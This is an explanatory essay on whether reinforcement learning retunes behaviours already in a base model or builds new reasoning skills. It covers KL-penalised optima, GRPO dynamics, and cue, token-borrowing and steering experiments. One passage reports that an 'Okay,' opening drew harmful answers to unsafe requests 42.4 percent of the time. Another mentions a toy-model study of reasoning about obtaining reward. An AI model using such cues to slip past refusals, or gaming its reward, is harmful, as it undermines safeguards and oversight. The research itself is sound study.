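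Suppose a developer rewards a model only on number puzzles, and it learns to check nearly every result. When a user asks for a four-line birthday poem, the model counts the lines repeatedly. If training mostly retuned a trigger, the model should count correctly, since it is only checking at the wrong time. If it often miscounts, the checking routine may not work well outside puzzles. The form of the behavior helps identify the problem, as it did when biologists compared the pecks of feather-pecking hens.

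The mistakes should also depend on what the puzzles had in common. The model should make more unnecessary checks in a recipe full of quantities than in a letter of condolence, just as young vervets give eagle calls mostly at things in the air. Rewarding the model on a wider range of requests, including some where checking only adds length, should reduce unnecessary checks without making it worse at arithmetic.

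Even if reward makes a behavior rare on the training problems, a trigger learned in pretraining might still bring it out elsewhere. Developers could find such behaviors by surveying the base model before they start reinforcement learning.

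## What can reward change in a pretrained model?

A language model assigns some probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training with reward moves probability from some responses to others. The mathematics of this shift shows how far retuning alone can raise a model's accuracy. It also shows that many small changes of the same kind can add up to a new skill.

### Two places where probability can move

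As before, a response to the prompt x consists of an opening c and a continuation y, so its probability is p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c). Retuning the opening changes only the first factor. If the second factor changes, the model behaves differently after the same opening, because either a later trigger or a routine has changed.

The difference between a trained model p and its base model p₀ splits in the same way. Researchers often measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p / p₀) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the models agree and grows as the trained model favors responses that were rare under the base model. Because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the divergence has one part for openings and one for continuations. If training has changed only the opening, the continuation part is zero.

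### The optimum with a penalty

Trainers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If z is a complete response (opening and continuation) and r(z) is its reward, the best possible model is

p\*(z | x) = p₀(z | x) × exp(r(z) / β) / N

The number N makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that p\* maximizes the objective. Rearranging the formula gives r(z) = β log(p\* / p₀) + β log N, and substituting this into the objective turns it into β log N − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). Training cannot change the first term, so the objective is highest when KL(p ‖ p\*) is zero, which happens when p equals p\*.

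*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. With β = 0.1, the probability of a response with reward 1 relative to one with reward 0 rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A correct response that was 22,000 times rarer than a wrong one would become about as common.

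A response with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. The penalty also keeps it at zero, since giving such a response any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) derive in *The Invisible Leash* that when rewards are 0 or 1, the probabilities of all correct responses to a prompt grow by the same factor, so they keep the same proportions as in the base model.

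### When only the opening can change

Suppose a base model reasons step by step on 5 percent of attempts and is right on 80 percent of those. On the other 95 percent, it answers immediately and is right 20 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23 percent.

Now let training change only how often the model starts to reason. Each opening then counts as having a reward equal to its success rate. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these weights:

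- reasoning: 0.05 × exp(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 149
- answering at once: 0.95 × exp(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 7

The model now reasons on 149 / (149 + 7), or about 95.5 percent, of attempts. Its accuracy rises to about 77 percent, even though both routines succeed exactly as often as before. The average reward has gone up by 0.54, and the penalty is 0.27.

| β | Share of attempts with reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
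| Base model | 5% | 23% |
| 1 | 9% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 80% |

A weaker penalty allows more retuning, but retuning alone cannot raise accuracy above 80 percent, the success rate of the better routine. To raise it further, training has to change what the model does after the opening.

If training could also change the continuations freely, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would be right on more than 99.9 percent of attempts but would reason on only 17 percent. Reasoning produced 4 of every 23 correct answers in the base model, and the optimal model would keep that proportion. Most of its gain would come from instant answers becoming nearly always right.

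A real model can hardly improve that way, because it would need a different correction for each question and would have none for a question it had never seen. Starting to reason is a single change that helps on many questions. That may be why the differences Wang and colleagues measured in Olmo-3-7B were largest at the first two tokens. If so, reinforcement learning often retunes how responses begin because such changes carry over to new questions, not because the optimum requires it.

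### From five retuned steps to a new routine

The same kind of change can also produce behavior that was practically absent. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the base model takes each one with probability 0.1 once the previous steps are in place. It then completes all five about once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model completes all five in 59 percent of attempts. The complete solution becomes about 59,000 times more common, although each step becomes only nine times more likely.

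Each step depends on the text before it, so training could have produced the sequence by retuning five triggers. But the sequence also counts as a new skill if no cue could elicit all of it before training and the model now reuses it across tasks. No threshold in the probabilities separates retuned triggers from a new skill.

Training can get this far only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem unless at least one attempt in a group of eight succeeds.

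| Probability of each step | All five steps | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 99.9% |

If the model has a 0.1 probability of getting each step right, only about one group in 12,500 contains a success on the five-step problem. A problem that needs just one of these steps is much easier to learn from, since 57 percent of groups would contain a success. If training on such problems raised the probability for each step to 0.5, more than a fifth of groups would contain a success on the five-step problem. A mixture of easy and hard problems can therefore teach a sequence of steps that would almost never be rewarded in training on the hard problems alone.

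The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the model works carefully on one attempt in ten. On those attempts it takes each step with probability 0.9, and on the rest it almost never takes any of them. Each step still occurs about 10 percent of the time, but the full solution occurs on about 6 percent of attempts instead of 0.001 percent. Training then only has to make careful work more likely, which means retuning one trigger instead of five.

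Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the largest gains they measured could come from the model coordinating unreliable steps better. One of their tasks was to color 20 connected points so that no two neighbors had the same color. The starting model solved almost none of these problems in one attempt, but solved 90 percent at least once in 4,096 attempts. ProRL, a version with prolonged reinforcement learning, solved 88 percent in one attempt. The starting model may often have colored parts of the graph correctly but rarely all of it. On other tasks, training may only have taught the model to write answers in the format the checker accepts, although Wu and colleagues corrected for many format differences before scoring.

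### Which features does GRPO make more common?

The optimum is where training would end if it could search every response. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* examines what a single update does by analyzing features of responses, such as a particular step or phrase. A group contains G attempts at the same prompt, of which n succeed. A given feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures.

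The average reward is n/G, and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n)) / G. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, each success has a score of √((G − n)/n) and each failure a score of −√(n/(G − n)). Adding up the scores of all attempts that contain the feature gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign depends on the bracket. A feature grows if it is more common among successes than among failures on the same prompt, and shrinks if it is less common. Take eight attempts, two of them correct:

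| Feature | In successes | In failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out each step | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | +0.67 |
| Repeats the question | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Skips a step | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −0.17 |

Skipping a step becomes less common even though one successful attempt skipped one. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate only its successful attempts, so the model would copy the skipped step too. In the rewrite-grammar experiment, models trained this way produced many more invalid shortcuts than those trained with GRPO.

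The formula gives only the direction of the change. It leaves out the KL penalty and GRPO's limit on the size of each update, and it treats a feature as the same thing in every context.

### Accidental features

GRPO compares successes with failures but does not identify what caused a success. A feature that merely accompanies the cause can therefore also become more common.

Suppose half of a model's attempts are careful. The careful attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, and the rest succeed 20 percent. Careful attempts end with "This completes the solution" 70 percent of the time, and other attempts do so 10 percent of the time. The sentence comes after the answer, so it cannot affect whether the answer is right, but it appears in 58 percent of successes and 22 percent of failures.

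As careful attempts become more common, the sentence's overall frequency rises from 40 to 70 percent, even if careful attempts are no more likely to end with it than before. Once every attempt is careful, the sentence is equally common in successes and failures, so its frequency stops rising, but the reward doesn't remove it. Retuning a routine can thus also make the habits it acquired in pretraining more common.

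Random sampling can have a similar effect. In a group with only two successes, both may happen to contain a phrase unrelated to the answer. These coincidences should mostly cancel out over many groups, but a consistent association like the one in the example does not.

Training can also make a useful feature rarer. Suppose four of eight attempts contain no error and succeed, while the other four contain an error and backtrack, and one of these succeeds. Backtracking appears in one of five successes and all three failures, a difference of −0.8. Training may reduce backtracking overall because it makes errors less common, even if backtracking is the best thing to do after an error. To tell whether the trigger for backtracking has changed, researchers need to compare how often the original and trained models backtrack after the same error.

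Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general way to measure these effects. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements could help developers find out why an unwanted trait is spreading before they try to remove it.

### Retuning gives a routine more practice

So far each routine has had a fixed success rate, but a model may get better at a routine by using it more. The forum post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model that tracks how often a pattern of reasoning appears and the success rates of attempts with and without it. Each success rate improves faster when more attempts contribute to it.

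In the toy model, a pattern can take over because it starts with a higher success rate, or because it starts level with the alternative and improves faster. When the probability of an opening, p(c | x), rises, the model gets more practice with whatever follows c, and this practice can change the probability of a continuation, p(y | x, c). A training run could therefore retune a trigger first and then improve the routine.

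Reward can also suppress a promising routine. If reasoning is right 15 percent of the time and instant answers are right 20 percent of the time, reward initially makes reasoning less common. The model then gets less practice at reasoning and may never get good enough at it to outperform instant answers. Demonstrations before reinforcement learning could help by raising the initial success rate of reasoning.

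The post uses the toy model to study reasoning about how to obtain reward, and presents its results as hypotheses. The toy model assumes, for example, that getting better at a task without this reasoning doesn't help attempts that use it, an assumption the post calls probably unrealistic. The simulations solve equations and do not train a language model.

### What does a probability of zero rule out?

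The strictest argument against new skills concerns a model's support, the set of responses it gives a probability above zero. Training on the model's own attempts can't reward a response the model never produces, and the penalized optimum leaves that response's probability at zero. Reinforcement learning therefore seems able only to redistribute probability within the base model's support.

The argument is valid, but it rules out almost nothing for a language model. The model first computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

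probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The exponential of a finite number is above zero, so the model gives every token, and therefore every response of finite length, a nonzero probability. A correct proof of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.001, has probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. No one will ever see the base model write this proof, but it is in the model's support.

Sampling software can set a token's probability to exactly zero. In the rewrite-grammar experiment, for example, the software drew each token from the five most probable ones. But which tokens it excludes depends on the model's current weights. If an update raises a token from sixth place to fifth, the model can produce it on the next attempt.

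Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether a model's chance of solving a question exceeds some small threshold. They count a question as within the model's practical reach if at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. This test is more useful, but it can miss rare successes. After 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, training that visits the question 1,000 times, with eight attempts each time, would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, even if the rate never improved.

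The KL penalty may not limit the model much either. The rewrite-grammar experiment used β = 0.001, at which the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. Even if the only correct response started with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the optimal policy would give it nearly all the probability. But training could not find that response by sampling, so the difficulty of finding correct responses would limit the model long before the penalty did.

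Real training also loses some solutions, whereas under ideal reweighting a model's pass@k on a question never falls, for any number of attempts. Wu and colleagues found that one ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved in the same number of attempts, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a task about counting animals' legs, a ProRL model solved 28 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with 4 percent for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. Some individual gains and losses may be luck, since a rare success can appear in one sample and not in the next, but total losses exceeded total gains for all eight trained models that Wu and colleagues compared. This may be because all questions share the same weights, so an update that helps with one can make the solution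 to another less likely.

Shared weights can also help a model reach solutions it has never sampled. Reward on an easy problem may strengthen a step that is also needed for a harder one, making a complete solution to the harder problem more likely before the model has ever produced one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* similarly concludes that reinforcement learning assembles strategies from weakly supported parts rather than inventing them from nothing. If so, how far training can go depends mainly on which steps the base model can take often enough to earn some reward, and much less on which complete solutions it can already write.

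## How much of the gain comes from triggering what the base model can do?

If reward mostly retunes triggers, researchers should be able to get much of its benefit out of a base model without training it. Several groups have tried this by fixing the first words of the response, inserting some of the trained model's tokens, or adding steering vectors. They measure success as the share of the training gain that an intervention recovers:

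share recovered = (accuracy with the intervention − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

If the base model scores 40 percent, the trained model 60 percent, and the base model with a cue 55 percent, the cue recovers 15 of the 20 points gained from training, or 75 percent of the gain. This share can exceed 100 percent, because a cue can raise the score more than training does. It also depends on the training run, since the same cue recovers a smaller share of a larger gain. Shares from different interventions can't simply be added together, because two interventions may prevent the same mistakes.

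### Two opening tokens

Wang and colleagues searched for good openings without looking at any correct answers. They collected 20 openings that the base model often writes by itself and used each one to sample 16 responses to each of 30 practice problems. They chose the opening that led to the most agreement among the final answers. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a paragraph break followed by "Okay". They used the same two tokens on every problem in every test, so the cue could not contain hints about any particular problem.

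| Test | Base model | With cue | After reinforcement learning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 107% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |

On MATH-500 and HumanEval, the cue did as well as training, but on AIME 2024 it recovered only about half of the gain from training. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and the other tests are mathematics problems. The AIME, an American contest for school students, is among the hardest of them. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the shares of the gain measured on AIME are rough estimates.

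The cue also made responses longer, from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but the extra length does not seem to explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as the cue did and scored worse than no cue at all. The cue also kept its advantage when the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, from 1,000 tokens upward. Disturbing the response with a random token after the paragraph break did not help either, and accuracy was between 33 and 47 percent.

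Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same opening cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and the probability of the corresponding cue in Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma, from 0.04 to 0.58. When the untrained Olmo model continued openings written by the trained one, it was about as accurate as the trained model. Reinforcement learning added little when the cue was already in place. So in these runs, most of the gain on MATH-500 came from retuning how responses begin.

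Reward can tie a trigger closely to the wording of the training prompt, as it did in a larger model, Olmo-3-32B. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 89.7 percent of MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, but only 54.3 percent with a prompt that asked for the answer in a box. Adding a paragraph break and "Okay" raised the score with the boxed prompt to 92.4 percent. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 46.0 percent with the boxed prompt and 91.5 percent with a similar cue. It could therefore already solve most of the problems, and reward taught it to reason carefully after the training prompt but hardly changed its behavior after the boxed prompt.

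The effect of "Okay" depends on where it appears and can also depend on the punctuation around it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the word at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response, Olmo-3-7B got about 70 percent right. Inserting it in any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 percent, compared with 38 percent without it. After unsafe requests, the paragraph break and "Okay" led to harmful responses only 0.2 percent of the time, because the model usually reasoned about the request and declined. "Okay" followed by a comma, with no paragraph break, led to harmful responses 42.4 percent of the time.

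Opening tokens can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3 model that reasons at length even about simple factual questions. When they began its reasoning with about three tokens from a sister model's direct answer, the median response fell from 1,128 to 477 tokens and accuracy rose from 18.9 to 20.7 percent. Reinforcement learning that included such openings raised accuracy to 28.3 percent, so the opening alone produced only about a fifth of the gain. After training, the model gave a quick answer and then reconsidered it, which the opening alone did not reliably make it do.

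### Borrowing the trained model's choices

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tests how much of the gain comes from the opening of a response and how much comes from the rest. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the trained model with the untrained one on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem.

The main intervention runs the base model and the trained model on the same text. At each step, the software compares the two models' most likely next tokens. If they match, it samples a token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it inserts the trained model's most likely token, and the base model continues from there.

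| Condition | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Response begins with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", plus the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The software borrowed only about 4 percent of the tokens. The first borrowed token was always "Alright", so comparing the rows shows that later borrowed tokens added more than the first. Choosing the base model's own top token at the same places helped much less, so the benefit did not come simply from less random sampling. The 90.5 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 109 percent. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87 and 107 percent of the gain in three pairs of models.

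*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also tests whether training only makes the base model more confident in the responses it already prefers. The researchers used power sampling, which here aims to sample each response in proportion to the fourth power of its probability under the base model. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain on MATH-500 but gave no consistent benefit on AIME, so reward must also promote some choices that the base model does not already favor.

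Simple rules for making the base model imitate the trained model failed. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. One rule made the base model write "Wait" when it started a new section right after a formula, where the two models often differed, and accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. Another rule inserted "Wait" after an "Alright" opening, and accuracy fell to 0.3 percent. Pausing to reconsider evidently helps only at the right moment, and these rules often interrupted reasoning that was going well.

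### Why did the opening matter less here?

The word "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain in Qwen3-4B on AIME, while the cue that Wang and colleagues found for Olmo-3-7B recovered all of the gain on MATH-500. One difference is that AIME problems are harder than MATH-500 problems, and Olmo's cue also recovered a smaller share of the gain on AIME.

A good opening can improve the whole solution, but a long solution also depends on many later decisions. If training raises the chance of getting each of these right from 80 to 90 percent, the success rate rises from 64 to 81 percent on a problem with two such decisions and from 11 to 35 percent on a problem with ten. An opening that doesn't make those decisions more accurate will therefore recover a smaller share of the gain on harder problems, which require more of them.

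Difficulty can't be the only reason, though. Adding "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.1 to 30.0 percent, slightly above the trained version's 26.6 percent. That version had only 300 steps of training on the MATH problem set. The 4B model had 460 steps on a different set, and the longer training may have improved more of its later decisions.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* used the opening word the trained model used most often as its cue, while Wang and colleagues searched for the opening that worked best in each base model. For Qwen3-4B with one of their prompts, they selected "To determine", which recovered about 81 percent of the MATH-500 gain from their own training run. A better opening might therefore have recovered more than 35 percent of the gain on AIME.

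Two other differences are harder to judge. The AIME study used a chat-style prompt and stopped responses at 8,192 tokens, whereas the other study allowed up to 31,744. Neither study varied all these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

The papers' findings about where training changes the model also seem to conflict, though both could be true of the same model. Wang and colleagues found the largest differences at the first two tokens, but they averaged the differences at each position across many responses. Important disagreements at 4 percent of positions would hardly show in that average if they came at different places in different responses.

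### Are the later choices triggers?

Some of the borrowed tokens act as triggers. In one solution, the software inserted "Wait" just after the base model had added two numbers, and the rest of the response included a check for double counting. If the base model can do this check when something prompts it, the borrowed word changed only the timing of the check.

Most borrowed tokens look less like triggers. The researchers examined 38 successful responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts. About 75 percent of the visible changes were ordinary content words, many of them paraphrases, and fewer than 3 percent were words such as "Alright" or "Wait". Another 2 percent were numbers, and some of these corrected a value that broke one of the problem's conditions. Choosing the right number seems closer to doing the mathematics than to triggering a routine.

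The base model shows signs of uncertainty where the choice of token matters. Using only measures of that uncertainty and the token's position, a classifier could rank a position where the base and trained models strongly diverged above another position about 97 to 98 percent of the time. The classifier could locate these choices but not identify the better option, and training had changed which option the model chose.

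The borrowed tokens also supply too much information for this experiment to show that the base model already had the whole skill. Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the software borrowed about 250 per response. If the base model typically gave the borrowed token a probability of 0.2, each choice supplied log₂(1 / 0.2), or about 2.3 bits, and all 250 would supply about 580 bits. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes 10 bits. The borrowed tokens could therefore carry the answer and a good part of the method, though nothing suggests that they simply spell out answers.

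The word "Okay" is much better evidence on this point because it is the same for every problem. To choose the borrowed tokens, the trained model has to read the problem and everything written so far. As in the earlier five-step example, each choice may retune a trigger while the whole series is a new skill.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests a more precise test. Researchers could keep only the borrowed words that signal a pause or a check and insert them where the trained model would. They could then compare the result with that of a rule that inserts these words equally often. If well-timed pauses recovered most of the gain, the later choices would mainly be triggers. If the gain depended on borrowed numbers and content words, retuning would describe it poorly.

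### Steering vectors and a timing signal

Venhoff and colleagues tried to control when each reasoning behavior occurred without supplying the words. They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a "thinking" model trained to reason at length. Four of the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Another four were trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). The last, QwQ-32B, was trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

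The researchers sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each pattern of internal activity as a combination of a few recurring features. For each kind of step, they then found a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write what the thinking model would have written.

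In the resulting hybrid model, the base model writes the response and both models process it. Where their next-token predictions differ, the thinking model's activations determine which vector to add, and a small network sets its strength.

| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reward | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reward | 71% | 83% | 88% |
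| ORZ-7B | Reward | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | Reward | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Demonstrations | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Demonstrations | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The table gives the share of the gain that each hybrid recovered. That share averaged about 76 percent for the four models trained only with reward, and the hybrids steered only 5 to 12 percent of their tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11 percent for the distilled models, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8 percent.

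The average is 76 percent, but a large gap remains on harder problems. With ORZ-32B's vectors and timing, the base model rose from 61 to 82 percent on MATH-500, but ORZ-32B itself reached 96 percent. For the two largest models trained with reward, half or nearly half of the gain on the MATH problems remains unexplained. It could come from behaviors missing from the short list of categories, or from skills the base model lacks.

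Both the vectors and their timing mattered. In tests on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gain on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model. Adding the right vectors at random places made the smaller model slightly worse than its base model and recovered only 28 percent of the gain in the larger one.

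These tests do not show that the base model could already do everything the hybrid did. The thinking model processes the whole solution and determines when to steer, what kind of step to favor and how strongly to steer. Finding the vectors is also a kind of training, even though the base model's weights stay fixed. For the 1.5B model, 15 vectors of 1,536 numbers each would total about 23,000 numbers. The 13 trained numbers that let Qwen2.5 solve grade-school problems are much stronger evidence that the base model already had the method.

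The contrast between reward and demonstrations is more informative, because the researchers treated both groups the same way. They conclude that demonstrations change the reasoning behaviors themselves, while reward mostly changes when the model uses them. They acknowledge that their search may have missed good vectors for the distilled models. If their conclusion is right, the retuning hypothesis fits models trained with reward straight from the base much better than models that first learn from demonstrations. Many developers use both demonstrations and reward, including those of QwQ-32B and the main Olmo 3 reasoning model.

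### A signal that only the trained model uses

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* describes a vector that induces backtracking only in the fine-tuned model, even when the vector is computed from the base model. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, read the same reasoning texts. For each model, they recorded the activations roughly a dozen tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average activations elsewhere in the texts. The two resulting vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction).

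The base model's vector does not directly make words such as "Wait" more likely. Ward, Lin and colleagues interpret it as a concept that both models represent but only the distilled model has learned to use for backtracking. They looked into whether the vector represents uncertainty but reached no conclusion. It is active in many places where no backtracking follows, so it is probably only part of the trigger.

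This experiment counts against the idea that the right vector can trigger every trained behavior in the base model. It does not show that reward creates behaviors, because this reasoning model had learned from demonstrations. The result agrees with the low shares for distilled models in the hybrid experiments, including the share for R1-Distill-8B and its base model, the same pair used here.

Wang and colleagues also found no token cue that helped Llama-3.1-8B. Without worked examples in the prompt, it solved almost nothing with any opening they tried. With four worked examples, it solved 18.7 percent of MATH-500, and every cue they tested lowered that score. Three different methods have now failed to bring out the kind of reasoning that the model's distilled version shows. Someone may still find a cue that works, but Llama-3.1-8B is the best example here of a model that lacked a ready-made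 routine.

### What happens to individual features?

Researchers can also track a model's internal features during reinforcement learning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on the starting model and all its later checkpoints together. Each feature therefore means the same thing throughout training, and its rise or fall shows what reward strengthened or weakened. Their main starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was not a base model, because it had already been trained to follow instructions.

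The features that grew most responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas and answers. About 86 percent of the total increase came in the first 50 training steps. Du and colleagues report that adding these features to the starting model recovered around 80 percent of the gain, but the gain was mostly in formatting, and the reward required an answer inside special tags.

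| Measure | Starting model | With added features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and properly tagged | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Properly tagged | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Correct, ignoring tags | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

The differences in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance. The result shows that steering can teach the model to present its answers properly, but it provides little evidence about reasoning. Longer training had a larger effect, raising accuracy with the tags ignored from 30.0 to 40.8 percent after 2,000 further steps.

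The researchers tested whether newly solved problems had been out of reach for a real base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, and that it got right after training. With 64 random attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once, and an average of 23.5 percent of its attempts were correct. Training here made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, though larger samples on harder problems would better test whether training can do more.

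Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model raised its accuracy by only about 6 points at best, while training raised it by about 34.

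One possible reason is timing. The trained model kept these features active throughout a solution, but in the base model they gradually faded. Adding them at a constant strength may not have the same effect as activity that varies with each step of the solution, just as steering at random places failed in the hybrid models. Training may instead have changed how the rest of the network uses the features, as distillation apparently did with the backtracking direction. Adding the features when the trained model uses them would help decide between these explanations.

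Worked examples in the prompt recovered far more of the gain. They raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost the 76.0 percent it reached after training. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while training raised it to 61.4 percent. Such examples may teach the model new skills as well as trigger existing ones, but even with them the base model came close to the trained model only on GSM8K, which has the easier problems.

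### Did mid-training supply the reasoning?

All of these comparisons start with a finished base model, and some base models' training data already includes a lot of worked reasoning. In Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83 percent of the reasoning examples that other models generated. The cue may therefore work because mid-training taught Olmo both the opening and the reasoning that follows it.

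The "chicken" experiment by Wang and colleagues confirmed that such data can create a trigger. Before retraining, the opening "chicken" led the model to make up a problem about chicken nuggets. After retraining, the model solved the problem it was given, and its accuracy with this opening was only about one point lower than with "Okay". It still used "chicken" for the bird and the food elsewhere.

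They also broke the link by editing the data further so that "Okay" came before questions. The model then responded to the cue by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent. In another experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17 percent accuracy, up from 6, and "Think step by step" gave 15. The trigger can evidently be almost arbitrary, like the red light that came to set off courtship in quail.

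Changing a word in the data shows where the trigger came from, but it can't show where the reasoning came from, because the edited data still contained all the worked solutions. If Olmo learned to check its work by imitating those solutions, mid-training did much the same job as distillation, and reinforcement learning only had to make that checking more common. Reward would still have retuned a trigger, but we would learn little from the experiment about what reward can do for a model not trained on such examples.

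Mid-training can't be the whole explanation, because the "Okay" cue already improved Olmo's accuracy before that stage. Ordinary pretraining must have linked the word to useful reasoning to some extent, though it is less clear how much of the reasoning itself the model had learned by then. No cue was found for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that base models don't always have such reasoning ready to use, but Llama and Olmo differ in many ways besides the examples of reasoning in their training data.

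A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of Olmo whose mid-training data had the same mathematical content, but included worked reasoning for only one version. Researchers would search for the best cue for each version, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If mid-training supplies the reasoning routine, cues should recover much less of the gain in the version without worked reasoning. If that version still learned to reason well through reinforcement learning, and no cue had brought out the reasoning beforehand, reinforcement learning would have built a skill that mid-training usually supplies.

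## Does reinforcement learning ever build new skills?

When cues recover only part of a training gain, the rest may come from a new skill, or from an old one for which nobody has found the right cue. Researchers can also look for old abilities by letting the base model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times. If it eventually solves every problem the trained model can, training has probably just made existing solutions more common.

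### When the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, giving both versions of each model the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning questions, than its trained version did.

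In another run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Less varied sampling explains only part of this loss. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

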